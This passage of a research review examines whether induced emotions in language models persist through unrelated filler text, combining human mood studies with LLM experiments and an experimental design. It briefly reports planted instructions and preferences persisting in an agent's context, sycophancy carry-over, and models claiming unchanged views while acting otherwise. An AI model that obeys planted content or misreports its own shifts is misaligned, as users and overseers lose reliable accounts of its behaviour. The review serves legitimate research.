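Other findings fit the idea that the kind of distraction matters. In-Mind's *Do the Math* lists sums, Tetris and card sorting among the activities that can reduce negative feelings, and reports that walking back and forth is less effective than ranking countries by how industrialised they are. In *Room for Feelings*, Van Dillen and Hofmann propose a more general version of the account, in which emotional and neutral information depend on the same limited working-memory resources. Negative emotion may also reduce the working memory available for a task. In *The Impact of Negative Emotion on Visual Working Memory*, it lowered the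 estimated number of items people could hold in mind when the task was easy, although their accuracy did not fall significantly.

If the account is right, moods last partly because people renew them. *Cognitive Inhibition and Emotion Regulation in Depression* describes an extreme case, in which depressed people have trouble keeping negative material out of working memory, go over it repeatedly and become sadder. Mikels and Reuter-Lorenz (2019) add that people can keep a feeling in mind deliberately, for example by concentrating on their fear of a spider and noticing how strong it is.

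The digit task that Jonkman and colleagues used is easy enough that people can brood while doing it. Among students with many symptoms of inattention, those in the negative group reported more unrelated thoughts during the task than those in the positive group, though the difference was borderline significant. Within this negative group, students who tended to ruminate reported more of these thoughts. This is only weak evidence that people can renew a mood during an easy task, because the researchers did not measure whether the thoughts were negative, and students with few symptoms of inattention showed no such effect.

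On this evidence, the claim that moods survive distraction is too general. Moods lasted through several minutes of kaleidoscope patterns and may have lasted through the digit task, but they did not detectably last through serial recall or 19 minutes of planning puzzles. Two earlier studies by Pacheco-Unguetti and Parmentier used the same induction as Kaiser and colleagues, but the mood persisted to the end of the experiment. Their participants only had to say whether digits were odd or even, which is much easier than recalling eight digits in order.

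These comparisons cannot show that difficulty was responsible, because the tasks also differ in length and in other ways. Film-induced moods lost half their strength within about five minutes even when people had nothing to do, so a mood could easily disappear over 19 minutes even without the puzzles. Monno and colleagues also suggest that telling people when they had answered wrongly may have affected their mood. Van Dillen and Koole's experiments isolate the demands of the task much better, but they measured reactions to pictures people had just seen, so they do not directly show that working-memory load also shortens a mood that lasts ten minutes or more.

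Even so, a change of topic is a less reliable test than the textbook predictions suggested. If a model's spillover vanished after 2,000 tokens of logic puzzles, the model could still have been in an emotional state beforehand, because a person's sadness might vanish under similar conditions. We also can't assume that difficult filler would be especially disruptive for a model, because a model doesn't have to discard the distressing story to make room for a puzzle.

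### Separating a feeling from an active concept

Some experimenters have tried to distinguish a feeling from the idea of one without relying on how long it lasts. In *Emotion Concepts and Emotional States in Social Judgment and Categorization*, Innes-Ker and Niedenthal (2002) primed the concept of happiness or sadness in some participants by having them unscramble happy or sad sentences, and induced the emotional state itself in others. Participants in an emotional state made social judgements that matched how they felt. Those primed only with the concept did not show this bias.

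This is a problem for any theory in which a mood affects judgement only by activating emotional concepts, because priming those concepts should then have produced at least some of the same bias. Goldenberg and Gross draw a similar distinction between a model representing the concept of an emotion and being in the functional state.

A difference in strength could still explain the result. Watching or remembering something sad may activate the concept of sadness far more strongly than a word puzzle does, and stronger priming might also have biased people's judgements. The comparison gives a reason to think that an emotional state has effects that a mildly active concept does not, but it does not show whether the effects of the emotional state or those of the priming would last longer.

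The best human evidence that an induced mood can last comes from people who could not remember what had caused it. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) studied patients with severe amnesia after damage to both hippocampi, the brain structures essential for forming new memories of events.

Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* describes how the patients watched sad film scenes, including a funeral, on one day and funny scenes on another. The researchers asked about their emotions before the films, right after them and 20 to 30 minutes later. They tested the patients' memory five to ten minutes after the clips ended. The patients remembered few details, if any, but still felt the emotion at the last measurement.

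A healthy person who reports being sad 20 minutes after a film may have been sad throughout, or may have become sad again because being asked how they felt reminded them of the funeral in the film. The amnesic patients had little or no memory of the film, so their sadness must have depended on some change the film had caused that did not require them to recall it.

Amnesia also makes it less likely that participants were just being cooperative. Someone who has forgotten watching a film of a funeral has much less basis for guessing that the experimenter expects them to feel sad.

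A similar study of people with Alzheimer's disease had the same result. According to Discover Magazine's *The memory fades the emotion remains*, four of the patients could not recall any details of the sad films. All four still felt sad after the memory test, and three still felt sad 30 minutes later. The patients also stayed happy for some time after happy films they barely remembered or had forgotten.

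Feinstein and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a state can persist than Innes-Ker and Niedenthal do. Innes-Ker and Niedenthal showed that a feeling and a primed concept can have different effects, but their participants could still remember what they had read or seen. Feinstein and colleagues showed that a feeling can continue after people have largely lost conscious memory of its cause. They interpret their results as direct evidence that emotion can outlast "the conscious recollection for the events that initially triggered the emotion".

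People with amnesia often show normal priming for words they can't remember seeing, so the films could have left sad concepts active without leaving a conscious memory of the films. Priming alone still doesn't fit the results well, because the patients said they felt sad, and half an hour is far longer than semantic priming lasted in any of the experiments with words. The results from Innes-Ker and Niedenthal also suggest that activating a concept is not enough to reproduce the effects of a feeling. But the groups of patients were very small, and the researchers relied on the patients' own reports of their emotions.

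Memory Key reports that the healthy comparison group stayed happy for about as long as the patients did, but got over their sadness sooner. It suggests that forgetting the details of an unhappy event may prolong its effect. If so, remembering the cause might help people recover, perhaps because they know why they feel bad and can put it aside. With a language model, one would more naturally expect that being able to re-read the distressing story would prolong its effect. There were so few patients, though, that the difference between the groups may not be reliable.

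### When an earlier choice carries the effect

A feeling can last without a memory of its cause, and behaviour can stay changed after a feeling has gone. Andrade and Ariely (2009) demonstrated this in *The Enduring Impact of Transient Emotions on Decision Making*. They made participants angry or happy in a way unrelated to the decisions that followed. The participants then played an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Angry participants were more likely to reject unfair offers.

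Andrade and Ariely waited until the emotions had faded and then had the participants play further games, including some in which one player alone decides how to divide the money. The earlier emotion still affected what people did. They offer two possible reasons. People like to be consistent, so someone who has rejected an unfair offer may treat that decision as a guide to what they want and repeat it. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone who has rejected a low offer may expect other players to reject one too, and take that into account when making their own offers.

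In both cases, the emotion affects the first choice, which then affects the later ones. An experimenter who looked only at the later choices could easily conclude that the anger had lasted. This mistake would be less likely if participants made no choice until the anger was gone, because they would have no earlier decision to repeat.

The same thing could happen in a language model. Suppose the model rates the job offer straight after the distressing story, reads the drainage passage, and then rates a similar offer in the same conversation. If the story lowered the first rating, the second may be low because the first is still in the context window and the model is matching it. The filler would then seem to barely reduce the spillover, whether or not any emotional state had lasted. Other replies could have the same effect. If the story made the model's comments on the drainage text gloomier,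 those comments would be part of the input when it rated the offer.

### How far the human contrast goes

In people, moods typically last longer than semantic priming. People still feel measurably worse several minutes after a sad film clip, whereas priming in ordinary lexical decision tasks disappears within seconds. If an effect on a person's judgement lasts through half an hour of unrelated activity, a mood is a far more likely explanation than semantic priming.

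Over shorter delays, a strong priming effect can last at least as long as a weak mood. Becker and colleagues still found semantic priming after a two-minute pause. By then, the sad slideshow in the study by Kuijsters and colleagues no longer had a significant effect on pleasure. How long either effect lasts also depends on what people do during the delay and how the experimenter measures it, so no single delay separates priming from mood.

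The drainage passage would be a poor test even for a person. Its 1,500 words take about six minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Kuijsters and colleagues stopped finding a significant effect of the short films after roughly that long, and their participants had only been watching patterns. A reader who had to concentrate on the passage might have little measurable sadness left by the end, even though the mood was real at the start.

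The experiments with amnesic patients are a better precedent because the patients stayed sad after they could no longer recall the films, so the length of the delay was only part of the evidence. The closest equivalent for a language model is to make the distressing story inaccessible to its attention before it rates the job offer, then check whether the rating is still lower.

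## What has been measured in language models so far

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run the full test on a language model, with an emotional induction followed by unrelated filler and then an unrelated test task. Some studies follow an emotion through a model's activations, but the text after the emotional message is very short or still concerns that message. Others measure the effect of an induction on an unrelated task, but without filler. The research closest to the filler design is on planted preferences and instructions, and doesn't involve emotion.

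### An emotional word followed by identical text

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a message from someone who has been married for ten years. One says things have been really "hard" lately, and the other says really "good". The remaining 20 words are the same in both. They say the couple are throwing a big anniversary party the next day and ask what to do. Any difference in the activations over those 20 words must come from the one word that differs.

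The researchers compared how active the "happy" vector was in the two versions. At "hard" or "good", the gap was largest in the model's early layers. Over the shared text, the gap nearly disappeared from the early layers but remained in the late ones. How much remained is unclear. The main text calls the late-layer difference "substantial", but the graph's caption says it peaked at "throwing" and then persisted at "low levels". At the last token before the model's reply, "happy" was again much more active in the "good" version.

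The emotion vectors' activity at that last token predicts the tone of the reply well. In a separate test with eight prompts, it correlated at 0.87 with their average activity over a 20-token reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. The late gap therefore probably reflects the reply the model is about to write, which will be more cheerful for a happy couple than for a struggling one.

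This test differs greatly from the drainage passage because the lag is only twenty words and the party is closely related to the marriage. A party means something different for a couple in trouble, so any competent reader would remember "hard" when interpreting it. The experiment shows that late layers keep emotional context available when it is relevant, but it can't show whether they would do so when the context no longer mattered.

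If the caption is right, the difference was small during the shared text and grew again when the model had to respond. This result is still useful because an experimenter who measured activations only during the shared text might have concluded that the emotion was nearly gone.

In another experiment, the researchers found a similar return using 16 texts that gave two people different emotions and then mentioned both people again. When a person was mentioned again, the vector for that person's emotion had a low value in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The researchers conclude that the model retrieves the emotion when the person comes up. This is more like remembering someone else's emotion than remaining in an emotional state.

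### The search for a constant signal

Because these vectors rise and fall with the text, Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a signal that tracks a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the emotion isn't relevant. They created dialogues in which a preamble describes a character's emotional state, and the character then expresses the emotion, hides it, or talks about something else. They trained a probe to identify the emotion from the activations during the character's turns and tested it on a held-out 10% of the data. With 15 emotions, guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

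| What the character does | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---:|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The neutral-topic condition is the closest to the drainage passage. The probe's accuracy there was nearly six times chance, but only about half its accuracy in the other conditions. Taken at face value, this suggests that a probe can detect a character's emotion even while the character talks about something neutral.

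The researchers doubt that the probe detects a general signal of emotion. They ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. Even in these passages, the activations were very low. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The held-out dialogues would have had the same quirks, so good accuracy on them doesn't rule this out.

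The detector was more accurate when a character hid an emotion or discussed other people than when the character expressed the emotion openly. This is also odd, since one would expect open expression to be the easiest to detect.

The failed search shows that this probe is poor evidence for a constant signal, though such a signal could still exist. Even a reliable probe would not show where the signal came from. The preamble was probably still in the context window during the neutral conversation, so the model could have produced the signal by attending to the description of the emotion.

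### An emotion that stays readable during the reply

The longest lag in any study of activations is 400 tokens, in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*. The study gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, emotional messages in the style of Reddit posts and had them write replies of up to 512 tokens. It then trained a probe to identify the emotion of the original message from the activations at a single token of the reply. The probe also received the token's position, so it could use different signs of the emotion early and late in a reply.

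The seven categories were six basic emotions and "neutral". A similar probe, applied to the model's final layer just before the reply began, chose the right category 79% of the time for Qwen and 77% for LLaMA, compared with about 14% for guessing. Accuracy fell over the course of the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded much sooner. Disgust also faded much sooner than anger, although the probes often confused the two. The researchers describe joy and surprise as having a shorter "half-life" but give no figure for it.

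This decay profile could reflect the content of the reply rather than a fading mood, because the reply is about the emotional message. A model answering an angry complaint may still be apologising 300 tokens later, and a probe could identify anger from the apology. The researchers suggest much the same explanation, that the models keep using a calming or sympathetic tone after negative messages but acknowledge good news only briefly.

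Their other results fit this explanation. Another model, which judged the emotion expressed in each reply, classified only 18% of Qwen's replies to angry messages as angry, and 16% of LLaMA's. Yet anger was among the emotions that stayed readable longest. The probe was probably detecting how a model responds to an angry person rather than anger that the model had taken on.

The labels are another weakness. Qwen3-32B labeled most of the messages by emotion, and rewrote or generated many of them to express a particular emotion. One example the paper lists under "sadness" tells someone that "they're all so beautiful". Errors like this would probably lower accuracy at every lag, so they are unlikely to have caused the decay, but they could distort comparisons between emotions if some labels are less reliable than others.

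A follow-up could use the same messages and probe but have the user ask about something unrelated, such as drainage, before the model replies. If the probe still detected the emotion 400 tokens into the reply, the reply's subject could no longer explain the result.

### An order to calm down

*The Spite Doesn't Vanish* makes the strongest claim for lasting emotion in this literature. It is an unreviewed report on Zenodo, where anyone can post research, and it describes tests on four model designs. One model had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to make models' responses more acceptable to people. Another had only 1.1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

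In the tests, each model was put into an emotional context and told to calm down, and the distance of its activations from a baseline was measured. The report gives "inertia ratios" of 0.77 to 1.12. A ratio of 1 would presumably mean the activations were as far from the baseline after the command as during the emotional text. Some models wrote that they were now approaching the matter calmly while their activations were 1.2 to 1.5 times further from the baseline than before. The report concludes that the emotional states have "genuine inertia".

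If the measurements are sound, telling a model to calm down does not return its activations to their starting values, and a calm-sounding reply is poor evidence that they have returned. Telling a model to forget its feelings may therefore be an unreliable way to reset it between trials.

These results are weak evidence of how long an emotion lasts. The command refers to the emotion, whereas neutral filler would change the subject. It is also a single instruction rather than neutral text of increasing length. Distance from a baseline does not measure emotion, because almost any new text moves a model's activations, including the words "calm down". A large distance could therefore reflect the command itself. Interpreting the ratio would require knowing how far the same command moves the activations of a model that has read nothing emotional.

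### An unrelated task with no filler

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Iowa Gambling Task, which is as unrelated to the induction as the job offer is to the distressing story. The player chooses 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a draw but have penalties large enough to lose money overall, while the other two pay $50 a draw and make money in the long run. The player has to work out which decks are profitable from the results. The score for each block of 20 choices is the number from the profitable decks minus the number from the losing ones.

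To induce an emotion, the researchers had the model imagine a scene that would provoke it and describe the scene in about 100 words without naming the emotion. They then placed the description in the conversation as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling. In one scene meant to induce anger, a friend loses a job to someone who has never contributed anything. The game followed immediately. In its standard version, the decks were treasure chests.

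The experiment had no filler text, but the rounds of the game worked somewhat like filler. Each one added text about chests and points, so later choices were further from the angry scene than earlier ones. If the scene had acted as a short-lived prime, its effect should have been largest in the first block and smaller in the second.

The researchers tested four models, each as three types of agent. The "Query" agent receives a list of past results before each choice, the "ReAct" agent reasons briefly before acting, and the "Reflexion" agent keeps short notes on what it has learned. The table shows how much anger changed the score in rounds 1–20 and in rounds 21–40. Each score can range from −20 to 20.

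| Model | ReAct | Query | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | −0.33, then +2.00 | −1.00, then +1.00 | +2.44, then −2.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.78, then −1.67 | −0.56, then −0.22 | +3.00, then −3.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.33, then +0.44 | −1.67, then −5.89 | −0.56, then −0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.78, then −3.22 | −1.78, then −2.56 | −3.22, then −1.56 |

Only one of the 24 differences is statistically significant, the −1.78 for Qwen3-4B as a ReAct agent in the first block. With that many comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance. The simple average of the twelve differences in each block is −0.5 in the first and −1.5 in the second, so there is no sign of an effect that starts strong and fades. But each condition had only 18 runs, and the individual scores are too uncertain to show that an effect grows. Over all 100 rounds, GPT-oss-20b as a Reflexion agent finished with similar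 results whichever emotion the researchers had induced.

Anger had clearer effects on how some agents explored the decks. As a Query agent, Qwen2.5-7B settled on a single deck (chose it three times in a row) about 11 rounds earlier under induced anger ($d=-1.29$), while GPT-oss-20b settled later ($d=0.85$). GPT-oss-20b also seemed slower to adjust after poor results. As a Reflexion agent, it did worse in the second block after a poor first block under induced anger than after a similar start without it. Qwen3-4B showed a weaker, non-significant version of the same pattern.

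These results are hard to use as evidence about persistence because an agent that settles on a deck early will keep scoring differently for many rounds, even if the angry scene no longer influences it. Andrade and Ariely found the same problem in people. Ho and colleagues concentrate on the first 40 rounds because later choices depend more and more on what the agent has already done and learned.

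The angry scene also stayed in the conversation throughout, so an agent could re-read it as easily in round 100 as in round 1, apart from competition from the text in between.

The lack of an average effect also doesn't show that the emotion faded, because it may never have taken hold. To check the induction, the researchers had models rate how pleasant and how intense the emotion expressed in each description was, and instructed them not to rate their own emotion. Three people also identified the intended emotion about 95% of the time. These checks show that the descriptions expressed the intended emotions, but not that writing or reading them changed the model's state.

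In the neutral runs, the agents only played the game, while the angry runs also included an emotional passage, so any difference between them could come from the extra text or from its emotion. *Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions* (2026) separates these effects by testing six commercial models in three conditions. The "cold" condition presents all the facts of a scenario in one message, the "neutral" condition spreads them over several turns, and the "distress" condition adds expressions of burnout, loneliness and desperation to those turns. Comparing cold with neutral gives the effect of a longer conversation, and comparing neutral with distress gives the effect of the emotion. However, the final question comes without any filler before it and is about the decision the distressed user has been discussing, so a model might reasonably answer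 differently because it now knows how the user feels.

### Near and distant questions

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) provides some evidence on whether spillover is largest on questions close in meaning to the induction, as the priming explanation predicts. Each "digital twin" is a language model that answers survey questions as a particular real person, using a long description of that person's background and personality. "Affective priming" here means recalling and writing about an emotional event, which is closer to what psychologists call a mood induction than to semantic priming.

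Fan had Llama-3.1-8B simulate 100 people. In one experiment, the simulated people wrote about either a time they felt grateful or their morning routine. In another, they wrote about either an event they could control or one they could not. They then answered three sets of questions. The first checked whether the writing had induced the intended state, the second concerned something closely related to it, and the third something more distantly related. The table gives the effects in points on a seven-point scale, along with the results of an earlier study that used the same materials with real people and with twins based on the larger model GPT-4.1.

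| Induction and measure | People | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gratitude: induced state | 0.81 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Gratitude: elevation, the uplift from seeing kindness (near) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Gratitude: empathic concern (distant) | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Lack of control: induced state | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Lack of control: fatigue (near) | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Lack of control: desire for predictability (distant) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

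For Llama, both effects on near questions were highly significant, at more than 0.6 standard deviations, and neither effect on distant questions was. A broad mood should have affected the distant questions too, so the pattern looks more like activated concepts. But this is weak evidence against a maintained state, because a real feeling can also fail to affect answers to distant questions. Gratitude clearly changed how people felt but had no measurable effect on their empathic concern.

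Distance in this experiment means difference in meaning, not lag. The model wrote about the event and answered all the questions in one response, with no filler text in between. The distant questions came last, so they were slightly further from the writing, but a few survey items are unlikely to explain much of the drop. Some of the near questions about fatigue were unusually closely tied to the induction, because they asked how tiring it had been to recall and describe the event.

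Fan also ran the survey without the writing task. Simulated people who had written nothing gave the same average fatigue rating as those who had written about lacking control, and both groups gave higher ratings than those who had written about being in control. Compared with writing nothing, writing about being in control seems to have lowered fatigue, and writing about lacking control seems to have had no effect. The fatigue items make only partial sense when there is no event to describe, so this may not be the right interpretation either, but it shows how much the size of an induction's effect can depend on the baseline.

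In other conditions, Fan replaced the writing with steering towards gratitude or lack of control. This changed the answers even though there was no emotional text to re-read. Stronger steering had larger effects on the induced state, and in the gratitude experiment one strength matched the effect of the writing. Because Fan steered the model at every token, the experiment shows that a constantly present condition can change a model's answers, but not whether the effect would have continued after the steering stopped. The effects of such a condition can also differ from those of emotional text. For example, steering towards being in control lowered the desire for predictability by 0.63 standard deviations, while the writing had no reliable effect on that measure.

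### When the cause keeps coming back

The most dramatic emotional behaviour in these studies builds up over a conversation. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) asked nine models questions, including number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model rated each response for frustration from 0 to 10. A 3 or 4 meant moderate negative emotion, such as a model saying it was deeply frustrated, and the highest scores were for incoherent breakdowns.

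Across eight turns, the average rating for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a rating of at least 5, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The rejections could be as plain as "No, that's not right. Try again."

This shows accumulation rather than persistence, because the user rejects the model's answer again before each new response, so the cause never goes away. Kaiser and colleagues similarly kept people in a bad mood by showing another unpleasant picture before each trial. Gemma's earlier frustrated responses also remain in the context window, so by the eighth turn its output could simply be continuing their tone.

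A smaller experiment by Soligo and colleagues removed the repeated rejections. They took responses rated 7 or more, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest and had models continue from there. No model consistently recovered, including a version of Gemma that they had trained on 280 pairs of responses to prefer calm ones to frustrated ones. In the main tests, this training had reduced the share of responses rated 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%, but 38% of the trained model's continuations were rated 5 or more.

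A model that almost never becomes frustrated by itself will often continue in the same tone when someone else has written a frustrated start to its response. The text seems to be the simplest explanation, since the model had not been through the events it describes. But the model is continuing from the middle of a distressed response, where more distress is the most likely continuation. The experiment shows how strongly immediate context affects a model, and it would test persistence only if the user changed the subject first.

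*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion et al., *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) is the best-known attempt to reduce an induced emotion, and it has a related limitation. Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 traumatic stories followed by relaxation exercises, and measured its anxiety with a questionnaire designed for people. The relaxation text is a second induction that pushes in the opposite direction. If the anxiety score falls, the relaxation text may have changed the answers directly, whether or not the effect of the stories had begun to fade. If the score stays above its starting level, the relaxation text hasn't fully offset the stories, but that doesn't show how long their effect would have lasted through neutral text. Replacing the exercises with an equally long neutral passage would help separate fading from the effect of the relaxation text.

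### Whether emotion lasts longer than other content

If emotional text has effects that last for thousands of tokens, it matters whether other text does too. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) studies what happens when someone plants unwanted content in an AI agent's input. It is a security paper, but one experiment is structured almost like a filler test. Wang planted the content in a conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, added distractor turns, and checked at intervals up to the tenth turn whether the content still affected the answers. Each condition had ten runs, and another model judged each answer.

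| Planted content | Affected answers at the start | Affected answers at turn 10 | 95% confidence interval at turn 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False fact, such as a wrong capital city | 0% | 0% | 0–28% |
| Preference, such as always recommending Python | 100% | 100% | 72–100% |
| Persona or style of signing off | 90% | 10% | 2–40% |
| Instruction, such as including a certain phrase | 100% | 100% | 72–100% |

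The preference and the instruction showed no decay. The same content had the same effects when three different services ran the model, so the persistence probably comes from the model rather than the software around it. The false facts had no effect even at the start, so we can't use them to measure decay in this model. Wang suggests that Llama could correct them from its own knowledge but had no such basis for rejecting a preference. In a longer, 20-turn experiment, two versions of Qwen2.5-coder kept accepting false facts at the maximum rate.

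The instruction to recommend Python was still in Llama's context, and the model followed it when a question about programming languages came up. An effect can therefore persist through distractors without an emotion or a maintained state in any interesting sense. A similar result with a sad story would be surprising mainly because the story, unlike the instruction, does not tell the model what to do later.

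That difference also limits the comparison. "Always recommend Python" is explicitly about future answers, and the planted content applied to Wang's test questions. The design therefore has filler but no unrelated test task. The sign-off style may be a better parallel for emotional tone, because both concern manner. It mostly disappeared within ten turns, but this is one kind of style in one small model, and with ten runs the size of the drop is very uncertain.

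*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) finds a related kind of carry-over for behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It compares the directions of a model's activations with and without a behaviour. When a conversation switched between the two, the activations usually turned by less than the angle that normally separates them, apparently because the earlier behaviour limited the change. The effect varied between behaviours, and for one set of prompts the activations turned by nearly the full angle.

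Reading can also shift a model's opinions without any instructions. According to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), an article by one of the researchers, Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after receiving 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. The article first calls this training, but later explains that the models' parameters did not change. The text was in the context window, where it would have taken up roughly 107,000 tokens. Models shifted in the political direction of the texts they received, whether conservative or progressive, and more capable models often shifted more.

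Here too, the test questions were close to the subject of the reading, and no unrelated passage came between the two. The study shows that ordinary text can systematically affect later answers, but not how long the effect lasts after a change of topic. AIhub also reports that models sometimes answered that their views had not changed while making choices that implied they had. If emotional effects work the same way, asking a model how it feels after the filler could miss an effect that would show up in its rating of the job offer.

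So far, persistence does not appear to be specific to emotion. The clearest example of an effect that survives distractor turns without weakening involves preferences and instructions, and the best data on how emotional effects decay come from replies that were still about the emotional message. But these studies used different models, lags and measures, so they cannot show whether the effects of emotional text last longer or shorter than those of other text. Testing this would require giving the same model a sad story and an equally long unemotional one, each followed by the same filler. Both stories would need to have a clear immediate effect.

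## Designing the test: induction, filler, lags and controls

The experimenter should start with a pilot at a lag of zero, with no filler between the distressing story and the job-offer rating. If the story doesn't change the rating, there is no effect that could persist through filler. If it clearly does, the experimenter can design the rest of the test in the order the model receives it.

### The induction

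A story about someone else's misfortune is the easiest induction to control because the experimenter can fix every word, reuse the text with any model, and write an unemotional version with the same characters and setting. But emotion vectors mostly track the current text, so a story could strongly activate the "sad" vector without changing the job-offer rating.

An event that happens to the model in its role, such as a user insulting it or rejecting its work, is closer to what would put a person in a bad mood, but it also gives the model information about the user. A model might sensibly answer a hostile user more cautiously 2,000 tokens later, so the test task would no longer be unrelated to the induction.

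Ho and colleagues avoided this by placing an imagined scene in the conversation as the model's own account of how it felt. This also made the model less likely to reply that it has no emotions. However, a model that appears to have described itself as angry may just keep playing an angry character.

A bare list of emotion words, such as "grief, funeral, weeping", is most useful as a comparison because it activates the concepts without describing an event. If the list lowers the job-offer rating for as long as the story does, the persistence of the story's effect is poor evidence of a maintained state. The story is the best choice for the main test because it is the easiest to match with an unemotional passage.

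Making the story more extreme may not strengthen the effect much. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) describes experiments that put short first-person statements of the user's feelings before standard tasks, and more intense statements produced only modest additional changes. Statements written by people and by a model led to the same conclusions, so an experimenter who needs hundreds of stories could reasonably have a model draft them.

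The choice of emotion may matter more. When Ho and colleagues had six models rate the scenes for pleasantness and intensity, the models placed the anger scenes further from neutral than the sad ones (0.76 against 0.52), and the anger ratings varied less, though in two of the models the ratings for anger and sadness overlapped. An angry story might be better to start with than a sad one, but these ratings describe the text, not its effect on the model.

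### A matched passage without the emotion

Comparing an emotional story with no story confuses the effect of emotion with the effect of more text. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) scored six models from 0 to 100 on how strongly they encouraged a rash decision. The average score was 12.2 for a single message, 18.6 for several unemotional turns and 31.5 for turns with added distress.

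Without the middle condition, distress would have seemed to add 19.3 points instead of 12.9. The other 6.4 points were not statistically significant, but spreading the facts over several turns may still have had an effect.

Each distressing story needs an unemotional partner of equal length and vividness. If the story is about a lighthouse keeper whose daughter drowns, its partner could describe in as much detail how he replaces a cracked lens. Raters who don't know the study's purpose should find the two passages equally vivid but very different in emotion.

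A distinctive topic like this also lets the experimenter measure how long ordinary subject matter persists. After the filler, the experimenter can ask some copies of the model to name five things that might appear in a painting, then count the answers connected with lighthouses or the sea. The count and the job-offer rating are on different scales, so the experimenter should express each as a share of its own effect at lag zero.

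If both effects fade at the same rate, the emotional effect needs no special explanation. If the answers stop mentioning the lighthouse within 1,000 tokens but the model still rates the job offer lower after 10,000, the emotional content had an effect beyond that of the topic.

### Who writes the filler

Fixed text is better for the main test because every run then has the same words between the induction and the question, so the filler's wording can't explain a difference between conditions. The experimenter can present the text as a document from the user or as a conversation with both sides already written.

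Replies written by the model are closer to ordinary use, but any gloomy reply about a neutral topic such as drainage becomes part of the input for the next reply. The probe in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* could still detect the user's emotion hundreds of tokens into a reply.

Tone can also survive repeated rewriting. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) followed emotional texts as AI systems passed them on 100 times. A judge model still identified the original emotion in more than 89% of the angry, anxious and joyful texts, but in only about 32% of the hopeful ones and 4% of the disgusted ones. Passing on an emotional message favors preserving its tone more than discussing a neutral topic such as drainage does. But the differences between emotions suggest that with model-written filler, one emotion could outlast another just because models are more likely to reproduce its tone.

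Blind ratings can detect some traces of the induced emotion in the filler replies. The experimenter removes the induction, shuffles the replies and asks raters to identify the ones that followed a distressing story. Random guessing would be right half the time. With about 200 replies, the experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting that a rater who is right 60% of the time is doing better than chance.

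The raters can be both people and models. Shin and colleagues used a judge model that saw only the response text, then repeated the scoring with a model from another company. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.89. Two people also scored 72 of the responses. Their rankings agreed reasonably well with the judge's (0.70), but their scores were about 24 points higher, so an experimenter should use the same raters at every lag.

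Raters could still miss differences that affect a model. A stronger check is to swap the replies, so that those written after the distressing story follow the matched passage, and vice versa. If the job-offer ratings are low wherever the replies written after the story appear, the wording of those replies carried the effect. If the ratings stay low wherever the story is present, the model's replies can't fully explain them.

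### Separating length from content

A passage about drainage changes the topic only once, however long it is, so varying its length tests only the effect of length. To test the effect of content, the experimenter can compare different fillers of the same length, such as 1,000 tokens.

| Filler of 1,000 tokens | Example | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic continued | How lighthouse lenses work | Whether spillover fades without a change of topic |
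| One change of topic | Municipal drainage | Whether leaving the topic speeds up the loss |
| Several changes | Drainage, then typefaces, then cheese, then tides on other planets | Whether each new topic causes a further loss |
| Demanding task | Arithmetic with one-number answers | Whether effort matters as well as topic |
| Opposite valence | A cheerful account of a village fair | Whether another emotion can offset the first |

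There is some evidence that changes of topic weaken carry-over. *Old Habits Die Hard* compared conversations in which successive questions were similar with conversations in which the same kinds of question came in random order. The researchers measured how strongly behaviours such as refusing a request depended on whether they had occurred in the previous turn:

$$C=P(\text{present}\mid\text{present})+P(\text{absent}\mid\text{absent})$$

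$C$ is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. With similar questions, it averaged 1.31 overall and nearly 1.6 for refusals. Random ordering greatly reduced the carry-over for behaviours such as refusal.

However, putting similar questions together raises $C$ by itself, because a model that refuses one dangerous request would probably refuse a similar one even without any memory of the first. The researchers therefore tested one model with the question held fixed and only the preceding behaviour varied. For the two sets of refusal questions, $C$ works out at 1.17 and 1.05. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because this version used only questions that had produced both kinds of answer, but much of the original carry-over may have come from the questions. The filler test should therefore use the same final question after every filler.

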